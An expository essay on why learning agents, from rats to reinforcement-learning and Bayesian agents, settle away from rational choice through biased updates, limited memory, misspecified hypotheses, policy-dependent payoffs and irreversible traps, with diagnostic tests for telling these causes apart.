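Prospect theory, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979, describes how people depart from expected utility. They give too much weight to small probabilities, mind losses more than they enjoy equal gains, and judge outcomes against a reference point. *An Analysis of Decision under Risk in Rats* (Constantinople, 2020) reports many of the same biases in rats that chose between guaranteed and uncertain rewards.

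Prospect theory assumes that preferences are stable and involve no learning, but the rats' choices also kept shifting with the results of earlier trials. A reinforcement learning model reproduced both the biases and the shifts by updating its estimates with the subjective value that prospect theory gives each outcome, instead of the reward itself. One mechanism can therefore account for both findings, but this doesn't show that learning created the biases, because the subjective values were already part of the update.

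A related experiment links the shifts to the lateral orbitofrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain. In *Lateral orbitofrontal cortex promotes trial-by-trial learning of risky, but not spatial, biases*, Constantinople, Piet and colleagues (2019) found that this region helps rats adjust their willingness to take risks from one trial to the next, but doesn't play the same part in their learned preference for one side over the other.

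In *The rat frontal orienting field dynamically encodes value for economic decisions*, rats heard a tone indicating the size of a lottery's reward, then chose between the lottery and a sure reward. Nineteen of the 22 rats were risk averse, yet their choices were largely consistent with maximising some utility function. To show that rats break the expected utility rule, an experiment needs evidence that no utility function can explain, such as distorted probabilities.

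### Learners with little memory

An agent that forgets its earlier payoffs can't average them, however many it receives. Perepelitsa (2019), in *A model of discrete choice based on reinforcement learning under short-term memory*, studies an agent that remembers only its last k trials. The strength of each option is a fixed starting bias plus the average payoff from that option within those trials, or the bias alone if the agent hasn't chosen it. The agent then uses softmax choice. Its behaviour settles when it switches from A to B as often as from B to A:

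share of A × chance of leaving A = share of B × chance of leaving B.

Suppose the agent remembers one trial, β is 1, and each option's bias equals its average payoff, as in Perepelitsa's main analysis. The agent chooses between a sure payoff of 4 and a 50% chance of 10.

1. After taking the sure 4, its strengths are 4 + 4 = 8 for that option and 5 for the gamble. It leaves the sure option with probability 1/(1 + e³), or 4.7%.
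2. After winning the gamble, its strengths are 15 for the gamble and 4 for the sure option, so it almost never leaves. After losing, they are 5 and 4, and it leaves with probability 27%. The average is 13.4%.
3. The agent therefore takes the sure 4 on 13.4/(13.4 + 4.7) = 74% of trials, although the gamble pays more on average.

Dividing the chances of winning by five gives a choice between a 20% chance of 4 and a 10% chance of 10. By the same calculation, the agent now chooses the 10 on 52% of trials. This reverses its preference, which violates independence. Perepelitsa also proves that the agent can violate transitivity, preferring X to Y and Y to Z but Z to X. The agent does meet one elementary requirement of rational choice, which is that it doesn't prefer Y to X if X gives at least as good a chance of reaching every payoff level.

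More trials don't change this, because each new payoff replaces the last, but a longer memory helps. As k grows, the remembered averages approach the true ones, and the agent in the example chooses the 50% chance of 10 on 88% of trials and the 10% chance of 10 on 60%. Perepelitsa argues informally that the agent's ranking of options then agrees with expected utility if the starting biases are all equal or are proportional to the expected payoffs. Otherwise the biases can still reverse the ranking. For example, an option worth 4 with a bias of 2 will always look better than one worth 5 with no bias.

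Other researchers limit the number of internal states an agent can be in, and let it use them as it likes. Suppose a machine is equally likely to be good, paying on 80% of plays, or bad, paying on 20%. An agent that keeps count of payouts and blanks will eventually be almost certain which it is, but its count has no upper limit. An agent with only two states can do no better than remember the last play, so it is wrong 20% of the time. Martin Hellman and Thomas Cover derived the general limit in 1970. For this machine, an agent with m states has a long-run error rate of at least

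1 / (1 + 4^(m−1)).

The lower limit on the error rate is 5.9% for three states and 1.5% for four. A three-state agent can get close to its limit by moving between "bad", "unsure" and "good". It moves up after a payout and down after a blank, but nearly always ignores evidence that would move it out of "bad" or "good". If it acts on such evidence one time in a hundred, its error rate is 6.0%. Acting on it less often brings the rate closer to 5.9% but makes the agent slower to correct a mistake. If it never acts on such evidence, its first play permanently decides its answer, and it is wrong 20% of the time.

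Even with endless data, an agent with a fixed number of memory states can't become certain of the answer unless a single observation can settle it. The economist Andrea Wilson showed in 2014 that an agent making the best use of limited memory can behave in ways that resemble familiar human biases. It may discount evidence against its current view, and two such agents may disagree after seeing the same evidence.

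### Updates that favour safer or better-paying options

Some updates do move towards the prescribed choice, and Oyarzun and Sarin (2011), in *Learning and Risk Aversion*, work out what they have in common. They first ask when an update can be expected to make the safest option more likely on the next trial, whatever the payoffs in the environment. By "safest" they mean an option that every risk-averse maximiser of expected utility would rank at least as high as all the others. An update has this property if and only if it meets two conditions:

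- if all options have the same distribution of payoffs, the expected change in every choice probability is zero;
- the new probability of each unchosen option is a convex function of the payoff received, meaning that its graph is straight or bends upwards.

The second condition works against risky options. When the graph bends upwards, a variable payoff from the chosen option raises the probability of choosing the others more, on average, than a steady payoff with the same mean.

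The matching update fails the first condition when the agent learns only whether its own choice paid. Suppose two options each pay on 70% of trials and the agent currently chooses one of them 90% of the time. That probability changes by −0.24α on average, because most of the agent's failures come from the option it chooses more often. The agent drifts back towards an even split, although the equal payoffs give it no reason to change.

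Ordinary value learners can fail the same condition. If two machines always pay 0.5 and an agent values them at 0.2 and 0.8, each play moves one estimate towards 0.5, which changes the agent's choice probabilities. But its estimates will converge on the right values if it keeps trying both machines. Failing the one-step test therefore does not prove that an agent will go wrong in the long run.

The requirement is stricter for rules that favour the options with the highest average payoff. Oyarzun and Sarin report a 2004 result by Börgers, Morales and Sarin that an update must be linear in payoffs if it always raises the expected probability of these options. John Cross's 1973 learning rule is linear. It moves the probability of the chosen option a fraction x of the way towards 1, where x is the payoff on a scale from 0 to 1.

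Replacing x with a utility u(x) on the same scale, and slowing the update by a factor θ, gives an expected change in the probability p of choosing A over B of

θp(1 − p) × (expected utility of A − expected utility of B).

The agent therefore drifts towards the option with the higher expected utility. Oyarzun and Sarin prove that for any continuous utility function there is an update rule that, if slow enough, leads the agent to choose the best option with a probability as close to 1 as desired. An agent can come to behave like a risk-averse expected-utility maximiser without knowing or estimating any probabilities. One of their examples is a rule that James March simulated, in which the parameter that controls how strongly the agent responds to payoffs also determines its attitude to risk. When that parameter is 0.5, the agent values an even chance of 2 or nothing the same as a sure 0.68.

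These long-run guarantees assume slow learning, and faster learning can change the outcome a great deal. The agent that learned only from correct predictions of the light used Cross's rule, slowed by α. Szlak and colleagues state that this agent converges to maximising, and they allow any α from 0 to 1. But p = 0 is also a resting point, and at α = 1 the first correct prediction sends p to 0 or 1 permanently. If p starts at 0.5, 30% of such agents will predict the right side forever. At α = 0.5 at least 9% end up doing this, and at α = 0.1 fewer than one in a thousand do.

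## Environments in which more experience does not lead to the rule

An agent can explore enough, use a sound learning rule, and still settle away from the prescribed behaviour because of how it relates to its environment. Every hypothesis it considers may be false. Its payoffs may depend on its policy (the probabilities with which it chooses each action) as well as on the action it takes. A single mistake may have permanent effects, so that the agent can't safely find out what it needs to know. All this can happen in an environment that stays the same from training to deployment.

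### When the truth is not among the hypotheses

A Bayesian agent can only move belief between the hypotheses it started with. Suppose a bent coin lands heads 22% of the time, but the agent considers only two possibilities, 5% and 45%, and starts at even odds. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of 45% by 0.45/0.05 = 9, and each tail multiplies them by 0.55/0.95 ≈ 0.58. After 100 flips with 22 heads, the odds are about 300 to 1 in favour of 45%. After 200 flips with 44 heads, they are about 90,000 to 1. The agent follows Bayes' rule and stays coherent throughout, but more data makes it more confident in the false hypothesis that the coin lands heads 45% of the time.

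Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, proved that, under certain conditions, an agent's beliefs end up on a limited set of hypotheses even if none is true. These are the hypotheses closest to the truth in Kullback–Leibler divergence, a result that Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, extend to very large sets of hypotheses. For a coin with true probability p and a hypothesis q, the divergence is

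p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln[(1 − p)/(1 − q)].

This is 0.172 for the 5% hypothesis and 0.115 for the 45% hypothesis, so the agent settles on 45%.

The closest hypothesis in this sense can be the worse one for the agent's purposes. The true 22% is nearer to 5% than to 45%. Under the quadratic penalty, the agent would incur an extra 0.029 per flip by stating 0.05 and an extra 0.053 by stating 0.45. Bayes' rule still favours 45%, because an outcome counts heavily against a hypothesis that made it very unlikely.

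If two wrong hypotheses fit equally well, the agent may never settle on one. Berk gives an example in which beliefs do not converge at all, and a fair coin shows how this can happen. Suppose the agent considers only two chances of heads, 40% and 60%. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of 60% by 1.5, and each tail divides them by 1.5, so the odds depend only on the number of heads minus the number of tails. After 10,000 flips, there is about a 91% chance that the agent favours one hypothesis by more than 100 to 1. But heads and tails keep overtaking each other, so the agent keeps switching from near-certainty in one hypothesis to near-certainty in the other.

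With a continuous range of hypotheses, the agent can also become sure of one explanation when another fits just as well. In *Singular Equilibrium and Selection of Narratives*, Jin (2026) describes a worker whose poor results could mean that she has no ability, or that she has some ability and bad circumstances exactly cancel it. The first explanation needs one coincidence and the second needs two. Jin proves that Bayesian updating favours explanations that need fewer coincidences, or that still fit nearly as well when a coincidence is inexact. The worker therefore comes to believe that she has no ability, although both explanations fit her data equally well.

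### When the agent's choices also shape its data

Which wrong hypothesis is closest to the truth can depend on what the agent does. *Berk-Nash Equilibrium* (Esponda and Pouzo, 2014) gives the example of a seller who can charge 2 or 10. Average sales are 34 units at the low price and 2 at the high price, so average revenue is 68 or 20. The seller believes that average sales equal a − b × price, with a between 33 and 40 and b between 3 and 3.5. The true values are a = 42 and b = 4, both outside these ranges.

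If the seller always charged 2, the best fit would be a = 40 and b = 3. This matches the 34 units exactly but predicts sales of 10 units at the high price, for revenue of 100, so the seller would raise the price. If it always charged 10, every hypothesis that fits its sales would make the low price look better, so it would lower the price. The only stable pattern is to charge 2 on 35 occasions out of 36 and 10 on the other. The best fit is then a = 40 and b = 10/3, and both prices appear to bring in 66.7.

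The seller loses an average of 1.33 per period. It keeps trying both prices forever, yet never learns that one earns more than three times as much as the other. Esponda and Pouzo call this a Berk-Nash equilibrium, in which the agent's choices are the best ones given its beliefs, and its beliefs are the best fit to the data that those choices produce. Esponda and Pouzo prove that if behaviour settles at all, it settles on such an equilibrium.

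Whether behaviour settles depends on the problem. *Dynamics and Contracts for an Agent with Misspecified Beliefs* (2024) proves that, under certain assumptions, when a short-sighted agent chooses between two actions in a contracting problem, the share of its choices that go to each action converges to a Berk-Nash equilibrium. An earlier paper, Esponda, Pouzo and Yamamoto's *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models* (2019), gives examples in which the agent switches actions forever but the shares still converge, and others in which the shares do not converge either.

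Thompson sampling, in which the agent acts on a hypothesis drawn at random from its current beliefs, doesn't solve the problem. *Dynamic Decision-Making under Model Misspecification* (Dai, Chen and Qian, 2026) classifies what happens when such an agent considers two hypotheses about two options. Suppose machine A returns 0.3 on average and machine B returns 0.6, each with normally distributed noise of standard deviation 1. The table shows two agents, neither of which has the true pair of averages among its hypotheses.

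| Agent | First hypothesis | Second hypothesis | Long-run behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha | A returns 0.3, B returns 0.1 | A returns 0.1, B returns 0.6 | Settles on A or on B |
| Beta | A returns 0.9, B returns 0.6 | A returns 0.3, B returns 1.2 | Keeps switching |

Alpha's first hypothesis implies that A is better and fits A's returns exactly, so playing A strengthens it. The same holds for its second hypothesis and B. Alpha settles on one machine by chance, and if that machine is A, Alpha loses 0.3 on every later play. For Beta, playing either machine supports the hypothesis that the other is better. The two effects are equally strong, so in the long run Beta plays each machine half the time and loses an average of 0.15 per play.

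More exploration can help Alpha if there is enough of it. Each play of A moves the logarithm of the odds towards the first hypothesis by 0.2²/2 = 0.02 on average, and each play of B moves it back by 0.5²/2 = 0.125. If Alpha is stuck on A, it will escape reliably only if it plays B on more than about 14% of trials. Choosing at random on 10% of trials (ε = 0.1) means playing B on only 5%, so Alpha could still believe that B returns 0.1 after thousands of plays of B that averaged 0.6. An agent that kept a separate value estimate for each machine would avoid this error. More exploration does not help Beta, because its two hypotheses fit equally badly when it tries the machines equally often.

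Widening the set of hypotheses to include the truth would correct the coin example, the seller and both of these agents if they kept collecting relevant data. Even a rational agent may stop doing so. A tester can check for a missing hypothesis by comparing the agent's predictions with the returns it receives. For example, Beta expects 0.9 when it chooses A and 1.2 when it chooses B, but in both cases it receives 0.6 less than it expects.

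### When payoffs depend on the policy

In some problems, rewards depend directly on the agent's policy. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) introduces these problems with the example of a cautious self-driving car. The car may do well in a trial where other drivers don't know how it will behave. Once drivers learn that such cars always give way, they may cut in front of them more often, which makes caution less rewarding.

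The name comes from Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. An agent can take either a closed box alone or both that box and an open one that contains a small prize. A predictor has put a large prize in the closed box only if it predicted that the agent would leave the open box. In the version that Bell and colleagues use, the predictor knows the agent's policy but not its next random choice. If the agent takes only the closed box with probability p, the predictor predicts that choice with probability p. The rewards are as follows.

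| Action | Predictor expects one box | Predictor expects both boxes | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take one box | 10 | 0 | 10p |
| Take both boxes | 15 | 5 | 10p + 5 |

At any given p, taking both boxes pays 5 more. But the policy as a whole earns

p × 10p + (1 − p)(10p + 5) = 5 + 5p,

which is highest when the agent always takes one box.

An ordinary learner that keeps a value estimate for each action will not find this policy. If its behaviour settles while it still tries both actions often enough to learn their values, its estimates approach the average reward of each action under the policy it has settled on. Since it increasingly picks the action with the higher estimate, it can keep choosing an action only if no other action has a higher average reward under that policy. Bell and colleagues call such a policy ratifiable, a term from philosophical decision theory. In Newcomb's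 problem, the only ratifiable policy is always to take both boxes, which earns 5, half of what the agent could have earned.

More data only makes the agent's estimates more accurate, and these already rank the actions correctly for the policy in use. Exploration doesn't teach the agent to take one box either, and can prevent it from keeping a good policy. An agent that began by always taking one box and never explored would receive 10 every time and have no reason to change. The agent could instead compare whole policies. If it took one box throughout a long block of trials and both boxes throughout another, it would find that the first block averaged 10 and the second 5. Bell and colleagues mention methods that learn the value of a policy in this way, but say it remains to be seen whether these methods are practical.

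Whether the agent that takes both boxes has failed is disputed. Some philosophers hold that a rational choice must be ratifiable, and by that standard the agent learns the right choice. A tester who judges by average reward will score it 5 lower per trial.

### Learners that never settle

Bell and colleagues prove that a ratifiable policy always exists if the rewards change smoothly with the policy, but a learner may be unable to reach it. In the Death in Damascus problem, the agent chooses between two cities, and Death goes to each with the same probability as the agent does. The agent receives 10 if it avoids Death and 0 otherwise. If it goes to Damascus with probability p, it earns 20p(1 − p) on average. The best policy, and the only ratifiable one, is to choose each city half the time, which earns 5.

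At any given time, an epsilon-greedy agent prefers one city, so Death usually finds it there. Its estimate for that city falls until it switches to the other, where the same thing happens. With ε = 0.1, it earns 0.95 on average, and its earnings shrink to zero as ε does. More exploration helps here, because choosing entirely at random is the best policy.

Softmax agents can settle on a mixture if they become greedier slowly enough. Bell and colleagues tested this in a version of the problem where Death's victims in Aleppo still receive 5, so the best policy is to go to Aleppo two thirds of the time. Agents that reduced their randomness slowly reliably found this policy. However, Bell and colleagues also constructed a problem with three actions in which softmax agents almost surely never settle. Its only ratifiable policy is to choose all three equally often, and agents close to that policy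 tend to move away from it.

A variant of rock-paper-scissors appears to have the same effect. The opponent plays each move with the same probability as the agent, and the agent receives 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −10 for a loss. In simulations, both softmax and epsilon-greedy agents kept changing their preferred move, though Bell and colleagues have not proved that they never settle. An agent that did settle would average −3, because the only ratifiable policy is to mix the three moves equally, while an agent that always played rock would draw every time and receive 0.

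### An agent built for the worst case

Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, built an agent to cope both with missing hypotheses and with rewards that depend on the policy. It assigns probabilities to some hypotheses, as a Bayesian agent does, but can treat others as possible without giving them a probability. It calculates each policy's expected reward under the least favourable of these possibilities, then follows the policy for which that reward is highest. When there is only one possibility to consider, the agent behaves exactly like a Bayesian one, as simulations on four bandit problems confirmed.

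In one test, the agent chose between two machines whose payout rates could change on every play, between 30% and 70% for the first and between 40% and 80% for the second. The agent always played the second, which guaranteed an average payout of at least 0.4. A Bayesian agent certain that the first machine was better could average as little as 0.3. But Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that a Bayesian agent with a uniform prior would also have played the second machine.

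In Newcomb's problem, with an open box worth 1 and a closed box worth 10 or nothing, the agent took only the closed box whenever the predictor's accuracy was above 55%. This is the best policy, since above that level always taking one box earns more on average than always taking both. The agent did not have to learn this, because Aryal and colleagues gave it all the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy. That also left it no worst case to guard against. It succeeded because it compares policies instead of actions, and a Bayesian agent that did the same would have made the same choice.

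In the most informative test, the agent had to learn which of two machines paid out 70% of the time and which paid out 30%. In "risky" worlds, the better-paying machine was also a trap, with a small chance of making the agent lose 1,000. The worst-case agent treated both safe and risky worlds as possible but did not assign them probabilities. The table compares this agent with Bayesian agents that always chose the machine with the higher expected reward.

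| Risky worlds | Agent | Median regret |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | Worst-case | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expecting 99% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expecting 1% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Worst-case | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian, expecting 1% | 0.4 |

The worst-case agent avoided most of the losses caused by a badly wrong prior, but Thompson sampling did not (its median regret with that prior was 595.2). A Bayesian agent with an accurate prior did as well as the worst-case agent in risky worlds. In mostly safe worlds, the worst-case agent's regret was 39.6, equal to the loss from choosing the worse machine 99 times. Its caution reduces its reward even when there is no danger.

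All the agents considered both safe and risky worlds, so the truth was always among their hypotheses. The test therefore shows how an agent can cope with a bad prior, but not how it can cope when the true hypothesis is missing. Aryal and colleagues also limited the test to small sets of hypotheses and to problems in which choices have no lasting consequences, and they note that the agent's regret still grows linearly.

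### When a mistake cannot be undone

An agent can keep playing after a loss of 1,000, but if a mistake is permanent, it may never learn to act well, even when its prior includes the truth. Suppose machine A pays 1 on 30% of plays. The agent thinks that machine B either pays 1 on 60% of plays or is a trap, after which every machine pays nothing forever. If h is the agent's probability that B is a trap, switching to B is worth an average of 0.6(1 − h) per play and staying with A is worth 0.3, so the agent should avoid B whenever h is above one half.

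Playing A gives the agent no evidence about B, so h never changes. If B is safe, the agent loses 0.3 a play forever. Being patient makes no difference, because the possible loss lasts as long as the possible gain.

In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) study AIXI, Hutter's theoretical agent, which gives some prior probability to every computable environment and maximises expected discounted reward. For any computable policy, they construct a prior that gives most of its weight to an environment in which departing from that policy leads to zero reward forever. As long as the agent follows the policy, this environment makes the same predictions as the rest of the prior, so the agent never learns that it could depart from the policy without losing all future reward.

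With rewards between 0 and 1, a prior can put about 91% of its weight on the threat. The agent then values departing from the policy at 0.09 at most, so it will follow the policy as long as it expects more than 0.1 from doing so. It learns to predict the results of the actions it takes correctly, but not the results of those it avoids. The problem comes from the prior's weights, and adding hypotheses can't fix it because AIXI already considers every computable environment.

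Thompson sampling leads the agent to try actions it would otherwise avoid as too risky. Leike, Lattimore and colleagues (2016), in *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments*, study a version in which the agent draws an environment at random according to its current beliefs, follows the best policy for that environment for long enough to cover most of its discounted future, then draws again. If h is 0.6, each draw has a 40% chance of giving the safe version of B, so the agent will soon try B and find out whether it is safe.

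Leike and colleagues prove that, if the agent considers a countable set of environments that includes the true one, the expected difference between the value of its policy and that of the best policy shrinks to zero. The proof does not establish how fast it shrinks, and the agent may keep making mistakes forever, as long as they become rarer.

This guarantee is weaker than it sounds, because it compares the agent with the best policy from its current position. Once the agent has fallen into a trap, every action is equally bad, so every action counts as optimal. Leike and colleagues point out that an agent with this guarantee has to explore all the traps, in case one contains something valuable. With h = 0.6 and an accurate prior, agents that sample will eventually average 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 a play, less than the 0.3 they would have earned by staying with A.

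Thompson sampling can lose a lot of reward even without traps. In one of their examples, one machine is known to return 0.999 on every play, and exactly one of 100 others returns 1 while the rest return nothing. A Bayes-optimal agent that discounts the future by 1% per play stays with the known machine and, over 100 plays, loses 0.1 compared with always playing the best machine. Thompson sampling tries about 50 machines before it finds the best one, and loses about 50.

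To guarantee that average regret per play also shrinks to zero, Leike and colleagues require the environment to be recoverable, meaning that however badly the agent has behaved, switching to the best policy eventually regains nearly all of the value it could have had. The discount function must also decrease steadily, always give some weight to later rewards, and not extend how far ahead the agent looks too quickly. Without recoverability, regret can grow in proportion to the number of plays even if the agent knows the environment. Suppose it can take a reward of 1 now and nothing afterwards, or 0.3 on every play. With a discount factor of 0.5, the second option is worth only 0.6, so the agent takes the 1 and gives up 0.3 on every play after that.

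It is even harder for an agent to include the truth among its hypotheses when it faces other learning agents, because the hypotheses must cover agents as complex as itself. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) constructs a set of hypotheses large enough to do this. Even with this set, Bayes-optimal agents can still fail to learn good responses to each other. In the paper's example, two agents repeatedly show one side of a penny, and the first wins if the sides match. The second agent always shows the same side and wins only a third of the time, because its prior makes it expect worse results from doing anything else. If all the agents use Thompson sampling instead, the probability that each is responding almost as well as possible to the others approaches 1, even if they don't know the rules of the game at the start.

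An agent facing a possible trap therefore can't rely on more of its own experience. It learns nothing about the danger from safe choices, and exploring may destroy it. It needs evidence it can get without taking the risk itself, for example by watching another agent play machine B.

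## Finding which cause is at work and whether learning has ended

Limited data, poor exploration, a biased update and an unhelpful environment can all leave an agent with the same final error. A tester who can rerun the agent can often tell them apart by changing one thing at a time. Fu, Kumar and colleagues (2019), in *Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Deep Q-learning Algorithms*, did this in eight small environments where they could calculate the correct values. They started with a form of Q-learning that used exact calculations for everything except the neural network storing its estimates. They then put back the realistic parts, such as random samples and a store of past experience, and measured the error at each stage. Neither the constant change in Q-learning's targets nor the change in its data did much harm on its own, though many researchers had blamed them for unstable learning.

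### Repeat the run

The first test is to train the agent many times with different random seeds. Suppose an event has probability 0.22, and the agent's final bets average 0.25 across runs with a standard deviation of 0.04. The average squared error splits into two parts:

(0.25 − 0.22)² + 0.04² = 0.0009 + 0.0016 = 0.0025.

The 0.0009 is squared bias, which comes from an error the runs share. The 0.0016 is spread, the variation between runs. A large spread suggests limited data, noisy returns or chance events during exploration. A large bias suggests that something pushes the runs in the same direction, though the bias may still fade with more training.

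With five runs, the average bet has a standard error of about 0.018, so a bias of 0.03 could easily be luck. With 100 runs the standard error is 0.004. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017), researchers trained an agent ten times with identical settings, split the runs into two groups of five, and got learning curves that differed significantly. This one split shows that five runs can mislead, but not how often they do.

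Too few runs can also make the spread look too small. *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, used 20 seeds in each of eight environments. On two tasks the confidence interval was wider with 20 seeds than with three, because the first three runs happened to give similar results.

Plotting every run is worthwhile, because an average and a standard deviation can hide what happened even when there are many runs. If 64 runs out of 100 settled exactly on 0.22 and the other 36 on 0.303, the average would again be 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.04. Most runs would then have no error, and the tester should find out why the rest got stuck. *The Cross-environment Hyperparameter Setting Benchmark for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found many skewed and two-peaked distributions of results, and warns that three seeds would probably miss the bad runs in one of its tasks.

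In *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning*, Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2023) attribute the variation between runs to how each agent starts and the data it then sees. A tester can partly separate these two causes by giving several agents the same recorded outcomes but different seeds. If their bets vary as much as before, differences in the outcomes are not the main cause of the variation.

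### Lengthen the run

More training shows whether the error is still shrinking. A common model of a learning curve, which *Learning Curves for Drug Response Prediction in Cancer Cell Lines* (2020) applies to predictive models, is

error = c + a × n^(−b),

where n is the amount of data. On logarithmic axes, the curve is a straight line with slope −b until it flattens out at c. A steady slope points to slow learning (about −1/2 for an observer who counts outcomes, and −1/4 for an agent that judges each bet separately). A plateau points to lasting bias.

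Plotting bias and spread separately helps, because a single curve of their combined error can look like slow learning even when the bias isn't changing. Suppose the bias stays at 0.03 while the spread falls from 0.04 to 0.02 and then to 0.01. The combined error, which is the square root of the average squared error, falls from 0.050 to 0.036 and then to 0.032.

The slope of a learning curve does not identify the cause of slow learning. Novikov (2026), in *Learning curves in natural and artificial systems*, models a learner that masters situations one at a time, and defines its error as the probability that the next situation is one it hasn't mastered. If the learner masters each situation the first time it meets it, and the kth most common situation has a probability proportional to 1/k², its error falls with a slope of −1/2. Averaging out noise produces the same slope, but here the cause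 is that some situations are rare. Fitting a more elaborate curve may not identify the cause either. *EdgeBench* (2026) compared several S-shaped curves that fitted almost equally well, so the choice between them had to rest on other grounds.

A plateau can be just as ambiguous. In Novikov's model, forgetting produces one. A learner that masters an unfamiliar situation with probability 0.9 when it comes up, and forgets a familiar one with probability 0.1, levels off at 90% mastery.

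A plateau may also be temporary. Novikov cites an 1899 study of telegraph operators who stopped improving for a while as they moved from recognising letters to recognising words. Gradient learners that start with a strong preference for the wrong option can stop improving for millions of steps. Averaging can also create a plateau that no single run has. If half the runs suddenly improve at step 1,000 and the other half at step 100,000, the average curve is flat in between.

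No finite run can prove that learning has ended rather than paused, but starting some agents at the correct answer, 0.22, helps identify the cause. If they drift to 0.25, something in the learning rule or the environment is pushing them there. If they stay at 0.22, the original agents were probably slow or stuck.

### Change one thing at a time

**Switching off exploration at test** makes the trained agent always take the option it rates highest. If the departure from the rules disappears, the agent's estimates were good enough and its random choices caused the problem. But this test can hide a faulty learning rule. A probability-matching agent, for example, would always choose the more likely option and look like a perfect maximiser. The test also can't undo the effects of exploration, or the lack of it, during training.

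**Replacing noisy returns with their averages** shows whether an error depends on variation in the returns. A betting agent, for example, would receive a bet's expected penalty every time it made that bet. If the error disappears, more data still might not remove it, because agents that give more weight to bad surprises than to good ones, or that abandon options after bad luck, also go wrong only when returns vary. If the error remains, the tester should look at the reward itself, the available actions or the way the agent explores.

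**One test is to show the agent the payoffs of options it didn't choose.** If it then behaves as the rule prescribes, it had probably sampled some options too little. But the extra data could also explain the improvement, since with 51 possible bets, each trial updates 51 estimates instead of one. A control like the one in Rich and Gureckis's simulation separates the two effects by keeping the original amount of feedback but selecting it at random.

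**Refine the set of actions.** If a finer grid of bets reduces the error, the original grid was too coarse. But a finer grid also leaves the agent with less experience of each bet, which can increase the error and hide the coarseness of the original grid. The tester should lengthen training in proportion and include some probabilities that fall between grid points.

If enlarging the agent's memory shrinks the departure, the agent may have been too small for the task, or it may have used its memory badly. Tamborski and Abel (2025), in *Memory Allocation in Resource-Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, trained small networks that divided their units between lasting knowledge and knowledge of the current task. The agent earned a reward of about 0.2 per step with an even split and about 0.3 with only 10% of units for lasting knowledge. A much larger network earned about 0.3 with every split.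 A tester should therefore try dividing the memory differently before concluding that it is too small.

Fu and colleagues also found that their small networks often settled on estimates much worse than the best they could represent. This is probably because Q-learning builds each new estimate on earlier ones, so a network has to represent the intermediate values as well as the final answer. A larger network can therefore remove an error even if the smaller one could have represented a better answer.

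If extra memory makes no difference, the agent may be using its surroundings as memory. In *Artifacts as Memory Beyond the Agent Boundary*, Martin, Mince and colleagues (2026) trained agents to find a goal on a grid. An agent with 16 adjustable weights per action that could see the shortest path marked out earned more reward than one with 64 that could not. Removing such marks would show how much memory the agent needs without them.

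**Changing the environment.** To find out whether payoffs depend on the agent's policy, the tester can draw them from fixed distributions with the same averages and variability as before. To check for a missing hypothesis, the tester can make one of the agent's existing hypotheses true. If the departure then disappears, its cause was the relation between the agent and the original environment. But the change may also alter what the rule prescribes. In Newcomb's problem, for example, an agent that takes both boxes earns less than it could. If the contents of the boxes no longer depend on its policy, taking both earns as much as possible, although the agent has learned nothing new.

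Two causes can also cancel each other out. If one raises the agent's bets by 0.04 and another lowers them by 0.04, the bets look correct, and removing either cause makes them worse. If an apparent improvement to the agent increases its error, a tester should suspect cancellation and test other probabilities, where the two effects are unlikely to cancel exactly.

### An invented example

The figures in this example are invented. An agent learns from the quadratic penalty to bet on an event with probability 0.22. It chooses from a grid of 51 bets, and its learning rates shrink with experience. The tester trains 100 copies for 20,000 steps and records the bet each copy rates best, which excludes random choices from the start.

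| Test | Average bet | Standard deviation | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original agent | 0.25 | 0.04 | Both bias and spread |
| 16 times as many steps | 0.25 | 0.02 | More data reduces only the spread |
| Average penalties | 0.22 | 0 | Both errors need variable penalties |
| Penalties of all bets shown | 0.25 | 0.01 | Selective sampling does not cause the bias |
| Grid twice as fine, twice as many steps | 0.25 | 0.04 | The grid is fine enough |
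| Estimates stored to more digits | 0.25 | 0.04 | Memory is not the limit |
| Outcomes from a recording | 0.25 | 0.04 | The environment does not react to the agent |
| Equal weight on good and bad surprises | 0.22 | 0.04 | Unequal weights cause the bias |

The tester tries equal weights because the other results leave few explanations. The bias needs variable penalties, but it survives longer training and full feedback, so the update itself is the main suspect. If the agent multiplies bad surprises by w, its bets should settle at

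0.22w / (0.22w + 0.78),

which equals 0.25 when w is about 1.18. The same w predicts that the agent will bet about 0.44 on an event of probability 0.40, and the tester can check this with a new set of runs.

At 20,000 steps, the unequal weights cause 0.0009 of the squared error and limited data causes 0.0016, so collecting more data could help more than correcting the update. After 320,000 steps, limited data causes only 0.0004, and correcting the update becomes the better choice.

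### When a bounded agent has converged

All these tests are easier to interpret once the agent has stopped learning, but "stopped learning" is hard to define exactly. *On the Convergence of Bounded Agents* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2023) proposes two definitions for agents with a finite number of internal states. An internal state includes everything the agent carries from one trial to the next, such as its estimates, counts and learning rate.

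One definition of convergence uses the smallest number of internal states an agent would need to reproduce the learner's future choices, whatever happens next. This number never rises and can't go below one, so it must eventually stop falling. The learner's behaviour has converged once the number has stopped falling for good.

An agent can play machine A, which pays on 30% of plays, or machine B, which pays on 60%. It starts with B. If B pays on either of the first two plays, the agent plays B forever, and otherwise it switches to A forever. Before the first play, reproducing the agent's future behaviour takes four states: "no plays yet", "one blank", "always A" and "always B". This falls to at most three states after one play and to one state after two. The agent has then converged, but there is a 0.4² = 16% chance that it has converged on the worse machine.

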